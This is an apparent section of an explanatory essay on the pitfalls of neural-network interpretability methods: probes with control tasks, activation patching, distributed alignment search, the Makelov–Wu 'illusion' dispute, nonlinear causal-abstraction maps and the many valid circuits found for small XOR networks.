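In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe a toy network that takes a number x and computes the hidden values (x, 0, x). Its output is 0 times the first value, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third, which always equals x. A probe can read x perfectly from the first value, although the network multiplies that value by zero. The probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it.

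A probe can also learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. As a control, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random. ELMo cannot have learned these random tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes.

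Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can change which one looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 points against 26.0).

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control differs too much from real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control it always has the same tag, so the control favors memorizing. A control is more informative if it imitates a shortcut the probe might be taking. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control for probes that predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will help the model solve a task. Early states help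 more often, so a probe could score well by recognizing a state's position. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes outperformed it.

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse probing by reconstructing a network's activations from known features. They then leave out one set of features and measure how much more variance goes unexplained. In the top layers of a speech model trained to identify speakers, an ordinary probe could still recognize speech sounds. But leaving out the speech-sound features barely affected the reconstruction, while leaving out speaker identity left almost all the variance unexplained.

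This method also helps with correlated features. A probe that seems to find grammar may have detected only which words are present. In the language model BERT, grammatical features improved the reconstruction even when word-identity features were already included, so word identity alone does not explain the result. But a feature's share of the variance does not measure its importance to the network, as the missing ball in Pong showed. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds associations and cannot establish what the network uses.

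### Swapping part of a computation

To test an interpretation by intervention, we change a latent, run the rest of the network and compare the result with what the interpretation predicts. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. Suppose we think it first adds x and y and stores the sum at a certain location. We run it on (1, 2, 3) but replace the activation at that location with the one from a run on (4, 5, 6). If we are right, the network should output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. This swap is called an interchange intervention, or activation patching.

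A single swap may not be enough to distinguish between hypotheses about what the location contributes to the answer. The table shows the output for (1, 2, 3) under several such hypotheses when the activation there is replaced with one from each of two different inputs.

| What the location contributes | Output with (4, 5, 6) | Output with (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
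| y + z | 12 | 16 |
| x alone | 9 | 9 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 19 |
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |

The first swap rules out the last three hypotheses. Each number rises by 3 in that swap, so we need the second swap to determine which pair the network adds.

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can match the algorithm's variables to separate parts of the network so that intervening on a variable always has the same effect as intervening on its matching part. In practice, researchers sample many swaps, each of which replaces a part's value with the value it takes on another input. They report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps where the network's output matches the algorithm's output under the same swap.

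Geiger and colleagues applied the method to two networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A BERT model with 88% accuracy partly matched a logical algorithm for the task, while a network with 46% accuracy did not. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) applies the method to addition in GPT-2 small, testing at each layer whether the model still holds three separate numbers, has added two of them, or has the total.

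A variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers also need to find where it is. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the activations and swaps values along the rotated axes. Training chooses the rotation that makes the swaps produce the predicted outputs, so the search optimizes the same quantity that researchers later cite as evidence.

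### The right behavior through a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues showed that such a search can find a direction that the network does not normally use. Suppose we want their toy network to treat an input of 1 as if it were 5. Its hidden values are (1, 0, 1) for an input of 1 and (5, 0, 5) for an input of 5. Copying the third value from the second set into the first gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected.

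Suppose we instead patch along the direction that points equally along the first and second values. The two inputs differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along the chosen direction is (2, 2, 0). Adding it to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output is right, but the network ignores the first value, and the second is always zero in normal use. The patch uses information from the first value to activate a dormant pathway through the second.

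Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The model keeps track of whether the repeated name came first or second. They searched for a direction carrying this information in the residual stream and in one MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task. They then patched in activations from the same sentence with the first two names swapped.

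The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's log-odds for the right name over the wrong one, as a percentage of the log-odds without the patch. Above 100%, the average log-odds favor the wrong name.

| Patch | Preference removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
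| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The disconnected part of the MLP direction is the part that the layer's final matrix multiplies by zero. It has no influence in a normal run, yet removing it destroyed most of the patch's effect. Copying the whole layer's activation had no useful effect either, which is good evidence that this layer does not normally carry the signal. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. (Its disconnected part is the part ignored by the three attention heads that mainly read the signal.)

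Makelov and colleagues tested on new names, objects and sentence templates, so memorized examples do not explain the result. They found a direction with a stronger effect even after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random numbers. In the larger GPT-2 XL, similar patches could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and this effect also vanished without the disconnected part.

### A dispute about what counts as an illusion

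Several developers of distributed alignment search rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They pointed out that the toy network's third hidden value, which is supposed to be faithful, fails the same check. When they removed its disconnected part, the patch kept only 20% of its effect.

That figure depends on the length of the vector used for the patch. Removing the disconnected part shortens the vector, and Wu and colleagues did not rescale it to length 1. With rescaling, the faithful patch keeps its full effect, but so does the supposedly illusory one. Without rescaling, the illusory patch keeps 40% of its effect, more than the faithful one. The check therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in the toy network, which supports the reply's conclusion though not its exact argument.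 Makelov and colleagues themselves say that the distinction is artificial there, because a rotation of the hidden values swaps the two directions' roles. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP layer with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model.

Wu and colleagues also argue that a patch that switches only 4% of answers has found nothing. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a patch that removes about half of the model's preference matters, because several components often contribute to one signal and three such patches would switch the answer. Wu and colleagues' criticism of the Eiffel Tower experiment is stronger. The search used a single pair of facts, so it could learn a direction that just inserts the other answer and would probably fail on any other fact.

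The two groups agree on most of the facts. In their own experiments on the same task, Wu and colleagues reached an interchange accuracy of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. The groups disagree mainly about what an explanation is for. Intervening on the MLP direction does influence GPT-2's answer, though weakly, much as editing "rabbit" to "mouse" in an NLA explanation could change a rhyme. But it would be a mistake to conclude that GPT-2 normally uses this direction to choose a name.

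### A free enough map fits any algorithm

Distributed alignment search can only rotate or reflect the activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map from activations to the algorithm's variables can be any invertible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network, tested with swaps between real inputs, under five assumptions:

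1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

For example, suppose the adding network adds y and z first, but we want to show that it adds x and y first. By the second assumption, the activation for (1, 2, 5) identifies the input, so the map can compute x + y = 3 and store it in one slot, with z = 5 in another. We then replace the value in the first slot with the sum from (4, 6, 9), which is 10. To pass the test, the inverse map has to return an activation that makes the network output 15, and the third assumption guarantees that one exists. The swap therefore succeeds even though only the map computes x + y.

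The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one. They used a small network trained to detect when two pairs of vectors match, meaning that the vectors are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, interchange accuracy fell in the third layer, which would suggest that the relevant variables are mainly in earlier layers. But nonlinear maps were nearly perfect at every layer, so they gave no such indication of where the variables are. Nonlinear maps reached over 80% accuracy even in an untrained network.

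In a repeat of the test, Pythia language models had to choose between two names. Nonlinear maps could match an algorithm to untrained models of every size almost perfectly, although the theorem assumes a network that solves the task. The largest model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map matched the algorithm to it nearly perfectly throughout training. Linear maps became more accurate at roughly the same rate as the model improved at the task.

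Some algorithms remained hard to match. In the vector task, one stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their nonlinear maps.

Interventions cannot distinguish a latent from an invertibly transformed version of it if we translate them along with the latent. The inverse map undoes the transformation, just as an unrestricted readout can undo any invertible change to the latent. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) states formally that an invertible translation of a model's variables and interventions carries its causal abstractions over to the new description.

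This is compatible with the result by Tolle and colleagues, who used interventions to identify the latent variables of a neural circuit. Their theorem assumes that each intervention sets particular latent variables and leaves the others unchanged, independently of the fitted model. An alignment search doesn't meet this assumption, because the learned map determines what counts as changing one variable.

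### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Incompatible explanations can pass the same tests even without a complicated map. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another checks whether only the first is true or only the second is. The network was small enough to search exhaustively for parts that could implement such algorithms.

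They found 85 circuits (subsets of the network's neurons and connections) that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates, for a total of 45,543. They also tested two algorithms with interchange interventions and found 159 ways to match them to the network with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but this effect levelled off after four gates. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

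These totals exaggerate the variety, because two circuits count separately even if they differ by only one connection. But the searches were incomplete, so they also missed some explanations. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the options to one. The networks were tiny, and a large language model that has to perform many tasks may allow fewer explanations of each, but nobody has shown that it does.

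### Stricter tests

One response is to restrict the map. Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear maps when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant features linearly. But *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even a linear map can combine causally unrelated features into something that imitates the variable researchers are looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. More flexible linear maps made false pathways like this one more likely, but rotations alone failed to find meaningful variables in the harder tasks.

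Testing on new inputs also helps. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested a map on different names, interchange accuracy was low, which showed that the map had fitted the training names. But Makelov and colleagues' MLP direction kept its effect with new names and templates, so an effect can generalize even when it depends on a pathway that the network does not normally use.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights as a control. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis that did not correct for the number of tests found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear maps fail the random-weights control because they work equally well on untrained models,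 and SAEs with partly random dictionaries raised a similar doubt about editing scores. The paper calls the control a low bar because two incompatible explanations can both pass it.

A prediction made before the intervention is harder to satisfy by accident. Makelov and colleagues give an example from the residual stream of GPT-2 Small. Earlier research had identified the attention heads that read the name-position signal, so they calculated the direction in the residual stream that would most shift those heads' attention from one name to the other. They did not tune this direction on patching results, but patching along it still removed 111.5% of the model's preference and switched 45.1% of its answers. The direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one found separately by search, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. This is much stronger evidence than a successful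 search alone, although it depends on the earlier research having found the right heads.

Méloux and colleagues also consider accepting several explanations, as physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that make identical predictions. This is reasonable if people only want to predict or control the behavior they tested the explanations on. It is riskier in new situations, because explanations that agree on every tested swap may disagree on the next one. For example, the three hypotheses about which pair the network adds all predict 12 when the swapped-in value comes from (4, 5, 6), but they predict 13, 15 and 16 when it comes from (4, 6, 9).
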